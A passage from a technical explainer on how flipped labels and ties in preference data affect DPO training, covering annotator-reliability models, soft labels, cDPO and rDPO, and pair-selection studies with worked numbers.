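Luo and colleagues also ask when it is possible to find every flip among n pairs. If every margin is at least (1 + ε) log n, for some fixed ε above zero, the chance of an error on any one pair is at most n^−(1+ε). Adding these chances over all n pairs shows that the chance of any error is at most n^−ε, which shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 pairs, log n is 9.2. With ε at 0.5, the condition requires every margin to be at least 13.8, which keeps the chance of any error to at most 1%. At a margin of 13.8, only one judge in a million prefers the other response.

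Conversely, perfect recovery becomes impossible if a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some constant. With equal odds of a flip, the chance of classifying 1,000 pairs like A and the vague answer without error is 0.9^1,000, or about 10^−46. But few developers need to find every flip, and a 5% error rate at a margin of 3 may be good enough.

The proof covers only labels that are fully honest or fully reversed, with no category for a tie. Luo and colleagues add that an annotator's reliability may fall between these extremes, for example if they sometimes guess, but that there is no way to estimate it for a single comparison without repeated labels or further assumptions.

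In practice nobody knows the true margin either, and a trained model's margin can be a poor substitute. With one label per pair, training may push the margin to 3 on a pair whose true log-odds are 0.41. Using the model's margin in the formula would then give an error rate of 5% instead of the true 40%.

Flips on close pairs also distort estimates of how strong preferences are. Honest labels on clear pairs nearly always agree, so those pairs show which features people prefer but not how strongly. The strength has to be estimated from how often honest judges disagree, which only close pairs show. Luo and colleagues point out that a flip on a close pair looks like an ordinary minority vote, so frequent flips there make preferences seem weaker than they are, whatever method the developer uses.

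### What more votes buy

Labels from several judges show how evenly opinion on a pair divides. The table assumes independent judges who make no errors. Its last column gives the approximate number of votes that a standard two-sided test needs to distinguish p from one half, at a 5% significance level with 80% power.

| p | Chance that three judges agree | Votes needed to rule out a tie |
|---|---|---|
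| 0.5 | 25% | |
| 0.6 | 28% | 200 |
| 0.7 | 37% | 50 |
| 0.8 | 52% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 12 |

If half the pairs in a file are ties and the other half have a p of 0.9, a developer with three votes per pair who treats unanimous pairs as clear and 2–1 pairs as ties will be right about three times in four. But if the other half have a p of 0.6, 47% of unanimous pairs are ties, so three votes give the developer almost no information about which pairs are ties.

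Failing to rule out a tie does not establish one. Showing with 95% confidence that p lies between 0.45 and 0.55 takes about 385 votes on a pair, even if they split evenly. Few projects could collect that many votes for each of thousands of pairs.

A result from classification suggests that, without further assumptions, one label per pair is too few even to estimate how many ties a file contains. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) studies items that each have a hidden true class and noisy labels. It shows that with C classes, one needs at least 2C − 1 labels per item to work out the classes and error rates without further assumptions. Two classes require three labels because there are three unknowns: the share of items in class 1, and the chance that an item of each class receives the label "1". Three labels per item can contain zero, one,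 two or three 1s, and the frequencies of these four outcomes give three independent equations, while one label per item gives only one.

Ties add a third hidden class, which raises the requirement to five labels per pair. If the order of the two responses is random, symmetry reduces this to four in the simplest case, where all non-tied pairs have equally strong preferences. Three labels are still too few. Suppose half the pairs in one file are ties and judges favor one response with probability 0.9 in the other half, while in a second file that probability is 0.78 for every pair. Three judges would all agree on 49% of the pairs in either file. Four judges would all agree on 39.1% of pairs in the first file and 37.8% in the second, but a developer would need nearly 6,000 pairs for that gap to reach two standard errors.

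### Asking the same judge again

New judges help measure q, but a second answer from the same judge can help separate p from f. The 60:40 vote shows how, assuming every judge has a firm preference. If p is 0.6 and nobody makes mistakes, no judge will give conflicting answers. If p is 0.8 and a third of the labels are flips, 44% of judges will give conflicting answers because they make a mistake in only one of the two.

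*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, tested whether people repeat their choices. Ten participants saw the same responses again three days later, without their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

Ignoring the "about the same" option on the scale, we would expect 68% agreement from people with firm preferences who make a mistake 20% of the time, because both answers are right in 64% of comparisons and both are wrong in 4%. We would expect the same figure from people who make no mistakes but have unstable preferences, and who independently pick their usual favourite with a probability of 0.8 each time. Repeating the comparison after three days does not distinguish these explanations. Asking "Did you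 mean to pick this one?" straight after the click might catch a misclick, but not a misread response.

### Tie buttons and strength ratings

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also rated how strong their preference was. They were so inconsistent on pairs they called "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. Such ratings can help explain a suspicious label. If a label contradicts a clear preference and the annotator called the chosen response "much better", a slip or a sharply different taste is a likely explanation. If the annotator called it "slightly better", the pair may just be close. This reasoning assumes that annotators use the scale in similar ways.

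*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) let judges call ties when comparing research ideas from a multi-agent system with ideas from other systems. Two human annotators expressed opposite preferences in 10% of cases and gave the same answer in 44%. In the other 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. If the annotators who called those ties had been forced to pick a winner and had picked at random, opposite choices would have risen to at least 33%. A developer who saw only the forced choices could easily have concluded that the flip rate was high.

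The same numbers also show a weakness of the tie button. Annotators have to agree on how small a difference counts as a tie, and these two evidently did not, so one annotator's "tie" can be another's weak preference.

### Knowing who gave each label

Annotator names connect labels on different pairs. If someone agrees with the other annotators on 39 clear pairs and disagrees on the fortieth, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation for the odd label. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, turn this idea into a model called Crowd-BT. It gives each item a score s, as in Bradley-Terry, and each annotator k a reliability η, the probability that the annotator's label matches the true preference:

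P(k picks item 1 over item 2) = η σ(s₁ − s₂) + (1 − η) σ(s₂ − s₁).

An annotator with an η of 1 follows Bradley-Terry. At 0.5 the labels are random and have no effect on the scores, and at 0 the model treats every label as flipped. When two items have equal scores, the formula gives a probability of one half for any η. Labels on ties therefore provide no information about an annotator's reliability, and the model has to learn it from pairs whose scores differ more clearly.

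In simulations with 100 items, 10 annotators labelled each of 400 pairs. When the annotators' average reliability was two thirds, plain Bradley-Terry put 80.0% of item pairs in the right order and Crowd-BT 86.9%. When the average fell to one third, Crowd-BT ordered only 10.9% correctly, because its starting values treated every annotator as reliable and the resulting ranking was nearly reversed. Setting the starting values from each annotator's answers to five pairs with known solutions raised this to 89.7%. Luo and colleagues describe the underlying symmetry in their own model, where reversing every label and swapping "reliable" with "unreliable" leaves the likelihood unchanged. Breaking the symmetry requires an outside fact or assumption, such as a few trusted answers or the belief that most labels are right.

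The simulations also tested how best to divide 4,000 labels among pairs. One label on each of 4,000 pairs gave an accuracy of 95.5%, 10 labels on each of 400 pairs gave 89.3%, and 20 labels on each of 200 pairs gave 79.3%. With known annotators, labeling new pairs improved accuracy more than repeating votes on the same pairs. But each item took part in about 80 comparisons, which provided plenty of other evidence for its score, whereas a response from a language model often appears in just one pair. The simulated annotators also made mistakes as often on clear pairs as on close ones, so the data contained flips but no weak preferences.

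The gain was smaller with real annotators. When 624 people made 12,728 comparisons of which of two texts was harder to read, Crowd-BT reached 69.8% accuracy and plain Bradley-Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair beforehand lowered accuracy to 67.0%. Accounting for annotator reliability helped less here because the annotators were already good. Crowd-BT estimated that about half were perfectly reliable.

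Crowd-BT treats an error as a slip that can happen on any pair. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses σ(β(s₁ − s₂)), where β is the annotator's competence, from −1 to 1, and is unrelated to the β in DPO. Under this formula, a less competent annotator struggles with close pairs but still gets most obvious ones right. The two formulas are hard to tell apart on close pairs. When the scores differ by 1, an annotator with a Crowd-BT reliability of 0.8 picks the better item 64% of the time, and one with a competence of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. When the scores differ by 4, the figures are 79% and 88%, so mistakes on obvious pairs are the best evidence of slips.

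Doubling every difference in score and halving every competence changes none of the competence formula's predictions, so Shejole and colleagues fix the scale of the scores by convention. Their method can estimate that one annotator is twice as competent as another, but it cannot determine whether the whole group is careful and has weak preferences or is careless and has strong ones, the same uncertainty as in the 60:40 vote.

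Both models also assume that there is one true preference. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which brings annotator reliability into language model training, makes this assumption explicit. The assumption fails on split pairs, which Zhang and colleagues found to be common. Suppose that 70% of annotators consistently prefer short answers, 30% consistently prefer long ones, and the pairs differ mainly in length. Crowd-BT would give the 30% a reliability near zero and treat their labels as evidence for the short answers. The real disagreement would look like a unanimous preference with many flips.

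### Similar pairs and outside judges

When each pair has only one label, the labels of similar pairs can substitute for the missing votes. Nguyen and colleagues estimate an item's label distribution from its own label and those of its nearest neighbours, assuming that people label similar items in similar ways. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) assumes that similar items have similar flip rates, because rates that vary freely from item to item are impossible to estimate. For preference pairs, a developer might pool a few hundred comparisons between an answer and a slightly shorter version of it. A 60:40 split across the group would suggest a weak preference, although any single pair might be an exception.

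Pooling fails when the errors themselves follow a pattern. If annotators often miss mistakes in confident answers, the labels on similar pairs will be wrong in the same way, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are correct. Luo and colleagues show that such flips can pull DPO towards the wrong feature even when they affect a minority of pairs. When this happens, their own method, which starts from a DPO model and learns a reliability weight for each pair, stays close to the wrong answer.

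An outside judge can catch these errors if it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the annotators. But adding several model judges may help less than it seems to, because two judges with the same preferences provide less evidence than two independent people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same answer in 82.0% of cases, but each matched the human answers in only about 64% to 65%.

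Even a perfect outside judge can only report which response most people prefer, and a label against the majority may still be honest. The exception is a pair on which all honest and attentive judges would have to agree. For example, if a program can check that one solution to a mathematics problem is correct and the other is wrong, and only correctness matters, any label favouring the wrong solution is a flip.

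## What happens when tied pairs are dropped or left in as they are?

Plain DPO treats a tied pair like any other, with the response marked "chosen" as the better one. In the main experiments on this question, leaving ties in usually kept the model closer to its starting point and slightly lowered its performance. Many developers therefore drop pairs that look close. This often raises benchmark scores, but a model trained only on clear pairs tends to assign large margins between responses of equal quality.

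### What DPO does with one tie

Take A and its rewording, and suppose that the pair's only label marks A as chosen. Each training step then raises m with a strength of σ(−m), which shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero. If t measures the amount of training on this pair alone, in units that absorb the learning rate, then

dm/dt = σ(−m), which gives m + e^m = 1 + t

for a start at m = 0. The margin reaches 2.2 after about 10 units, 4.6 after about 100 and 6.9 after about 1,000. It has no ceiling, although each further 2.3 takes ten times as long. At 4.6 the model's implied probability that A wins is 99%, for a pair where it should be 50%.

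Balanced labels remove this drift. When half the labels fall on each side, the slope of the average loss, σ(m) − p, becomes σ(m) − ½, so training pulls the margin back to zero whether it is positive or negative. The pull grows with the size of the margin. At a margin of 4.6, it is 0.49, while a clean pair's upward push is only 0.01. If both act on the same parameters, one balanced tie offsets nearly 50 such clean pairs.

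A developer can balance the labels exactly by including each tie in both orders. The two gradients cancel at m = 0, so the tie has no effect until training on other pairs moves its margin. Choosing one order for each tie by coin toss balances the labels only on average. Each tie then starts with a gradient of size 0.5 in one direction, and these gradients cancel only across many similar ties. Among 100 such ties, 55 might easily favor the same direction, and the best common margin would then be log(55/45), or about 0.2.

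Most files hold one label per tie, so the outcome depends on whether the model can learn each pair separately. In a single pass through the data, the model has little chance to memorise individual labels, and arbitrary labels on similar ties largely cancel. A large model trained for many passes is more able to memorise them, and each margin then tends to drift in its recorded direction. The labels also fail to cancel if they share a bias. If judges pick the longer response in 60% of ties, the model learns from those ties to prefer longer responses, with a best margin of 0.41.

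Ties also limit the margins on clean pairs that the model cannot distinguish from ties. Suppose a share s of similar pairs are ties with balanced labels, and the labels on the rest are unanimous. The best common margin is then log((2 − s)/s), which is 2.9 when a tenth of the pairs are ties and 1.1 when half are.

### Adding ties to translation and summarization data

Chen and colleagues tested this in their paper on ties, a 2024 preprint that appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. For Chinese-English translation, they fine-tuned BLOOMZ, a 7-billion-parameter multilingual model, on older test sets from a translation competition. They then sampled several translations of each source sentence (32 according to the preprint, eight according to their conference slides) and ranked them by BLEURT, an automatic metric that scores a translation against a human one. They took both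 clear pairs and ties from this ranking, using the translations with the closest scores as ties. They built French-English pairs in the same way but skipped the fine-tuning, because it had led to repetitive output.

For summarization, they used Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. Here they had no quality metric to rank the summaries, so they trained a DPO model on TL;DR and used its rewards to find summaries of similar quality.

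The experiment compared models trained on the clear pairs with models trained on the same clear pairs plus the ties, using a range of values for β. Both groups had all the clear pairs, so a shortage of clear data cannot explain a worse result in the second group. Distance from the reference model is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over the trained model's own responses. It is zero if training has changed nothing. The table gives the best score in each group and the smallest distance at which a model reached it.

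| Task and score | Before DPO | Clear pairs only | Clear and tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English, BLEURT | 61.6 | 67.1 at distance 29 | 66.6 at distance 18 |
| French-English, BLEURT | 74.8 | 76.5 at distance 11 | 76.4 at distance 9 |
| Summaries, win rate against human ones | 37.5% | 71.5% at distance 57 | 69.5% at distance 71 |

With tied pairs left in, the best scores fell only slightly, but at a fixed β the drop was sometimes larger. With β at 0.3, the win rate for summaries fell from 63.7% to 58.6% and the distance from 10.0 to 4.5. In Chinese-English translation with β at 0.5, the distance fell from 51 to 15, but BLEURT only from 66.5 to 66.4. In a few settings, ties increased the distance. The evidence for differences of this size is also weak. Chen and colleagues used one random seed. A reward model judged the summaries against 256 human-written ones, so a single win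 rate has a standard error of about three points.

The table leaves out one Chinese-English run trained only on clear pairs. With β at 0.1, that model had the highest BLEURT score of all, 67.7, but its translations were three times as long as the human ones. Its score on a second metric, COMET, fell from 77.9 before DPO to 70.2. When the researchers added ties at the same β, the translations were 1.16 times as long as the human ones and COMET rose to 80.0. Adding ties can therefore help keep the model near its reference when β is too small to do so. Raising β can have a similar effect, and in this experiment it also gave better scores.

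To check that the ties in the summarization data were close, Chen and colleagues reversed the recorded preference in every tied pair and retrained with β at 0.3. The win rate was 60.9%, compared with 58.6% for the original preferences. If the recorded preferences had contained much useful information, reversing them should have lowered the win rate.

The training curves for Chinese-English match the calculation for balanced labels. Margins on the tied pairs hardly rose, and margins on the clear pairs rose much less than without ties. As the loss on the clear pairs fell, the loss on the ties rose. The gradients stayed large throughout, whereas training on clear pairs alone settled after about 500 batches.

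Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller distance to the ideal policy, which keeps the reference model's probability ratio for tied responses. Equations 22 and 23 in their preprint are inconsistent, though. Equation 22 multiplies the reference ratio by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). The margin is β times the logarithm of that factor, so the βs cancel and leave log(p/(1 − p)), but equation 23 states the ideal margin with a β still in it. The derivation in the paper's appendix suggests that equation 22 is right and the β in equation 23 is a mistake. The conclusion about ties holds either way, because the logarithm is zero at p = 0.5.

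### Why clear pairs alone make a model confident about ties

The researchers also measured margins on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs that they had kept out of training. These are the means and standard deviations for Chinese-English with β at 0.1:

| Training data | Held-out clear pairs | Held-out tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |

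Both means for ties are close to zero, but only because large positive and negative margins cancel, so the spread is more informative. A margin of 13 in either direction means near certainty, and the model trained only on clear pairs gave most ties a win probability close to 0 or 1. Adding ties to the training data cut the standard deviation by almost two thirds. It fell by about the same proportion with β at 0.5 and at 1.

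Tied translations get large margins partly because they still differ in wording. As training raises the margins on clear pairs, it keeps increasing the effect of any wording associated with being chosen, including wording that differs between tied translations.

Clear pairs also give little information about how to weigh one strength against another. Suppose that quality is accuracy plus fluency, and that a model computes its margin as a times the lead in accuracy plus b times the lead in fluency. In a typical clear pair, the better translation leads by 2 on both, so the margin is 2a + 2b. Weights of 3 and 1 give a margin of 8, as do weights of 2 and 2, so the clear pairs fit both sets of weights equally well. In a tied pair, one translation might lead by 2 on accuracy and trail by 2 on fluency. Its margin is 2a − 2b, which is 0 with equal weights but 4 with weights of 3 and 1, a win probability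 of 98%. Balanced labels on the tie would favour the equal weights, because its loss is lowest when a = b.

Still, in plain DPO this calibration comes with smaller margins on clear pairs. Chen and colleagues' variants, DPO-RK and DPO-D, treat a tie as a separate outcome and avoid most of the loss in performance.

### What developers drop

The best-known example of dropping is Meta's decision to discard similar responses when training Llama 3, and Chen and colleagues' slides list Qwen 2 as another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also describes a safeguard for the remaining pairs, a loss term with a weight of 0.2 that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. This term helps because DPO's margin depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses, so it can grow while both probabilities fall. If β is 0.1 and training halves the probability of the chosen response but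 quarters that of the rejected one, the margin rises by 0.07. Researchers call this fall in both probabilities likelihood displacement and often attribute it to close pairs. Similar responses have similar gradients, so the updates that raise one and lower the other partly cancel, and the net update can be erratic.

DPO is still in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage after supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example responses), with separate preference data for the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. Recent projects also still filter pairs by how close the two responses are, though they measure closeness in different ways. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a project on small models that read text from images, scores each response. If the better one falls in the middle range of quality, at least 800 but less than 900, it must lead by at least 400 points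 for the pair to enter training. The project sets no maximum gap, because its developers consider large differences instructive.

*P²-DPO* (2026) filters pairs by the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. From 5,733 raw pairs, the developers kept those in the central 95% of the distribution of this difference. This filter probably keeps most ties, because two equally good responses of similar length will often have similar probabilities, which puts the pair near the middle.

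### Large gaps or small ones?

In most studies that compare subsets of data, models do better when trained on pairs with a large gap between the two answers' scores. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback, a data set of about 61,000 pairs scored by a language model, into three groups by the size of this gap. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The wider the gap, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Close pairs are common in such data. About half the pairs in UltraFeedback have a gap below one point.

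*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) found the same pattern with 5,000 pairs at each of three gap sizes (1, 2, and 3 or more). The researchers attribute the pattern to clearer guidance and to the model judge's mistakes, which seldom reverse the order of two responses with a large gap between them.

The widest gap is not always best, however. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and compared ways of choosing a pair. Pairs with a small gap did poorly. Pairing a response about two standard deviations above the prompt's average score with one about two below it usually worked best. With such pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three percentage points higher than with the conventional choice of pair. Even the worst choice of pairs did not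 make a model worse than it was before training.

Arguments for selecting pairs with small gaps are usually about the model's margin, not the gap between judge scores. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), for example, selects pairs with a small margin under a DPO model, regardless of their judge scores. A pair that already has a large positive margin produces almost no gradient, so training on it barely changes the model. But a large gradient doesn't guarantee that a pair is informative, since a tie at m = 0 gets as large a gradient as a clean pair that the model has not yet learned.

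Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the explicit margin, which comes from a reward model, with the implicit margin, which comes from the policy being trained. They note that the two measures often rate the same pair differently. Their selection score is the distance from the current implicit margin to the explicit one. Suppose two pairs both have an implicit margin of zero, but their explicit margins are 3 and 0. The first pair scores 3 and the second, a tie, scores 0. Selecting by implicit margin alone would treat them alike. Huang and colleagues report better results with the combined score than with either measure alone, across several base models and training losses.

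All of this depends on how well the scores measure quality. According to *Less is More* (2025), implicit and external margins correlate only weakly, and some pairs with high implicit margins have strongly negative external ones. A pair chosen for its wide margin under one reward model may also look ambiguous under another with similar benchmark results. Implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did agree closely, but this could reflect either useful knowledge or a bias that the two models share.

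There is also a sound statistical reason to keep some close pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, for a given difference in features between two responses, the information that one honest label gives about the feature weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response is preferred. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Ties between very different responses can therefore reveal a lot about how people trade one strength against another, while ties between near copies reveal almost nothing. A filter based on the score gap drops both.

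Pang and colleagues keep the close pairs but train on them with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on the pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.5, then uses the chosen responses from the other 7,387 pairs for supervised fine-tuning. A flipped label matters less there, because if both responses are good, either is a reasonable example. Across three benchmarks, MixDPO did better than plain DPO trained on all the data. The gain shows that close pairs can contain good responses, but not that their preference labels are informative.

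### Dropping pairs that a model finds hard

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) select pairs by how hard they are to learn. They split the data in half, train a DPO model on each half and measure its loss on the other half. They do this for three different splits, so every pair gets three losses from models that never trained on it. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the pairs with the lowest average loss and trains on them from easiest to hardest.

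Training on the easier half of the UltraFeedback pairs, sorted by difficulty, raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. The one-half cutoff was chosen partly from results on the same test prompts, so these figures may be too high, but scores on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, also rose. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

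To test whether the hard pairs were mostly flipped, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller data set. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label errors are not the main cause. The test provides little evidence about ties, because a reversed tie is still a tie. Many of the hard pairs could also have been flipped. If 30% were flipped, 30% clean and 40% tied, reversal would correct as many labels as it made wrong.

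Gao and colleagues' explanation is that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. When they trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% with 3 billion parameters to 71% with 7 billion and 81% with 14 billion. A true tie is a tie whatever the model's size, so the trend suggests that some hard pairs contain a real but subtle preference. But the trend could also arise because the same arbitrary labels harm larger models less.

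Filtering out pairs with high held-out loss can unbalance the labels on the ties that remain. If the held-out models give a tie a margin of zero, its loss is 0.69, between that of a clean pair with a margin of 2.2 (0.11) and a flipped pair with a margin of −2.2 (2.31). But models trained on clear pairs often give ties large margins. Suppose each tie has a margin of 2.2 in one direction or the other. Half the recorded labels will match the models' preferences and look clean, and the other half will look flipped. The filter keeps the first half and drops the second, so training on the remaining ties strengthens the preferences the models already have. Gao and colleagues report that Selective DPO favours longer responses, possibly because of a bias in the data. If the held-out models prefer longer responses, the unbalanced labels on ties would add to that effect.

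Hard pairs can also be concentrated in one subject. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Mistral model scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the low score to mathematical examples often being among the hard pairs and to the model often giving correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

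### Less data, easier data or fewer wrong labels?

Dropping close pairs changes three things at once: the dataset gets smaller, the remaining pairs are easier, and fewer of them are mislabeled. The table shows how the two sides of each comparison differ.

| Comparison | Amount of data | Ease of the pairs | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: clear pairs with or without ties | Differs | Differs | Similar, since a tie has no right direction |
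| Pang and colleagues: large or small gaps | Same | Differs | Probably differ |
| Gao and colleagues: all pairs or the easiest half | Differs | Differs | Probably differ |
| Gao and colleagues: hardest 40% as recorded or reversed | Same | Same | Differ |

The smaller dataset does not explain the gains, because training on pairs with large gaps also did better when the groups were equal in size. A filtering experiment can control for size by removing the same number of pairs at random. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) compares random removal of 5% or 10% of the pairs with removal of those that have the lowest implicit margins, both on clean data and with 20% or 40% of the pairs mismatched. Cho and colleagues keep the size fixed by replacing 5% to 30% of the UltraFeedback training pairs with equal-score pairs in random order. Lower performance could then come from the added ties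 or from the loss of the ordinary pairs they replaced.

Ease and label errors are harder to separate, because a judge makes more mistakes on close pairs. Suppose the judge's error in the score gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The judge will then reverse about 31% of pairs with a true gap of half a point, 16% with a gap of one point and 0.1% with a gap of three. Pairs with large gaps are therefore both easier and less often mislabeled.

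One result suggests that wrong labels account for only a small part of the gain from dropping the hard half. Gao and colleagues kept all the data and reversed the labels that a reward model flagged as wrong. This raised the win rate much less than dropping the hard half did, from 15.1% to 15.4% for the Mistral model and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B. But the reward model may have missed many errors, and reversing labels doesn't address ties.

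A better test would keep the close pairs the same and change the judge. *ξ-DPO* (2026) notes that strong reward models can reliably rank responses of similar quality, while weaker ones can do so only when the difference is more obvious. A researcher could label one set of close pairs with a weak judge and again with a strong one, then train the same model on each version. Only the labels would differ, so any improvement would come from them. If the model trained on the strong judge's labels still did worse than one trained on an equal number of large-gap pairs, the remaining difference would come from the closeness of the responses or from errors that even the strong judge makes.

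## How can a label be softened to fit a weak preference?

A developer can replace the win in a preference record with a soft label, a target between 0 and 1. Training then raises the margin only until the model's implied probability reaches that target. This suits weak preferences as long as the target is roughly right for each pair. A single correction for the whole file cannot fit each pair, because it treats ties and strong preferences alike.

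### A finite target for one pair

Let q be the soft label for response A, and measure the margin m in favour of A. The loss for the pair is

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m).

This loss equals the average loss over many honest labels of which a share q favour A, so one record can have the same effect as a large panel of judges. Its negative gradient with respect to m is q − σ(m), which is zero at m = log(q/(1 − q)).

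When q = 0.7, the push is 0.2 at a margin of zero, compared with 0.5 for a plain win, and it falls to zero at a margin of 0.85. If training on other pairs has raised the margin to 2.2, the push is −0.2, which lowers the margin. With q = 1, the formula is the ordinary DPO loss.

A label of 0.8 can mean that four in five people prefer A, in which case the margin should stop at 1.39. It can also mean that everyone prefers A but one record in five is wrong, in which case the margin should have no upper limit. Soft labels for individual pairs fit the first case, while conservative DPO and robust DPO, which apply one flip rate to every pair, were designed for the second.

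### Where the target comes from

The most direct way to soften a label is to use the judges' vote share as the target, but small panels give crude targets. Three judges can only produce 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If each judge prefers one response with probability p = 0.6, all three agree 28% of the time, and the pair then gets a target of 0 or 1, which no finite score gap can reach. A common remedy is to add one imaginary vote for each side. Three votes out of three then become four out of five, a target of 0.8, and two out of three become three out of five, a target of 0.6. This also makes strong preferences look weaker than they are.

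Strength ratings must be converted from words to numbers. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose writing the number into the annotators' instructions, so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. They call such graded answers ordinal feedback. They assume only that the labels for a pair average to its true p. That is a lot to expect of annotators, who must estimate other people's preferences as well as report their own. If the pairs they call "slightly better" really have a p of 0.6, a label of 0.75 sets the target margin at 1.10 when it should be 0.41.

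Score gaps also need to be converted to a soft label q, usually with q = σ(gap/T), where T is a constant called the temperature. A gap of one point gives a q of 0.73 if T is 1, 0.62 if T is 2 and 0.88 if T is 0.5. The log-odds of q are gap/T, so halving T doubles every target margin. In DPO, a developer could offset this by doubling β, at least if the model fits every target exactly. A tie has a gap of zero, so its q is 0.5 at any temperature.

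Other conversion errors are harder to undo. Suppose the scoring model adds a length bonus worth 0.85 in log-odds. Two equally good answers of different lengths then get a q of 0.7 in favour of the longer one, and no choice of T or β removes the bias. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) also points out that training a policy on a reward model's scores is partly circular. It requires a reliable reward model, which developers usually have to build from the same kind of noisy preference data.

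Language models used as judges can also supply probabilities. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three methods: prompting the judge several times and averaging its choices, prompting it for a numerical score, or reading the probabilities it assigns to the tokens for each choice. The first method measures how much the judge's choices vary between runs, which may not match how much people disagree.

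Overconfident judges are a particular problem because the log-odds change quickly when q is near 1. Raising q from 0.95 to 0.99 moves the target margin from 2.9 to 4.6, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.54 moves the margin by only 0.16.

### One flip rate for the whole file

Suppose a developer believes that errors have reversed a fifth of the labels but does not know which ones. If m is now measured in favour of the recorded choice, the probability of the recorded label is 0.8σ(m) + 0.2σ(−m), and the exact loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. Luo and colleagues note that this loss corresponds to Crowd-BT with the same reliability for every annotator.

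Mitchell's conservative DPO, or cDPO, from 2023 is simpler. It averages the DPO loss for the pair as recorded and the loss for the pair reversed:

−0.8 log σ(m) − 0.2 log σ(−m).

The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so this loss is at least as large as the exact one. It gives every recorded winner a soft label of 0.8. The margin for every pair with one label therefore stops at log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, whether the pair is clean, flipped or tied.

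Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Write ℓ(m) for the DPO loss −log σ(m). Their robust DPO, or rDPO, has the loss

[0.8 ℓ(m) − 0.2 ℓ(−m)] / 0.6 = 1.33 ℓ(m) − 0.33 ℓ(−m).

rDPO is unbiased in the sense that its average loss over random flips equals the loss for the unflipped label. Consider a pair whose unflipped label favours A, with m again measured in favour of A. Four times in five, the recorded label is correct and the pair contributes 1.33 ℓ(m) − 0.33 ℓ(−m). One time in five, the label is flipped and the pair contributes 1.33 ℓ(−m) − 0.33 ℓ(m). On average, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel and exactly one ℓ(m) remains, which is the loss for the unflipped label.

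rDPO is equivalent to using a soft label with a q of 1.33, which is higher than any vote share can be. Its push is always 0.33 stronger than DPO's. At a margin of zero, cDPO pushes with a strength of 0.3, DPO with 0.5 and rDPO with 0.83. rDPO also adds the extra push when a label is flipped, but in the wrong direction. Chowdhury and colleagues accept this because correct labels outnumber flipped ones whenever the flip rate is below one half.

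The methods also differ when there are many labels for one pair, or for a group of pairs that the model cannot distinguish. The table shows the best margin in that case when a random fifth of the labels are reversed.

| True preference p | Recorded share for A | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
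| 0.9 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.75 | No upper limit |

Flipped labels make preferences look weaker, and cDPO then weakens them further. Its benefit is that it stops a model from memorising individual labels with ever larger margins. rDPO recovers the margin for the true preference in every row.

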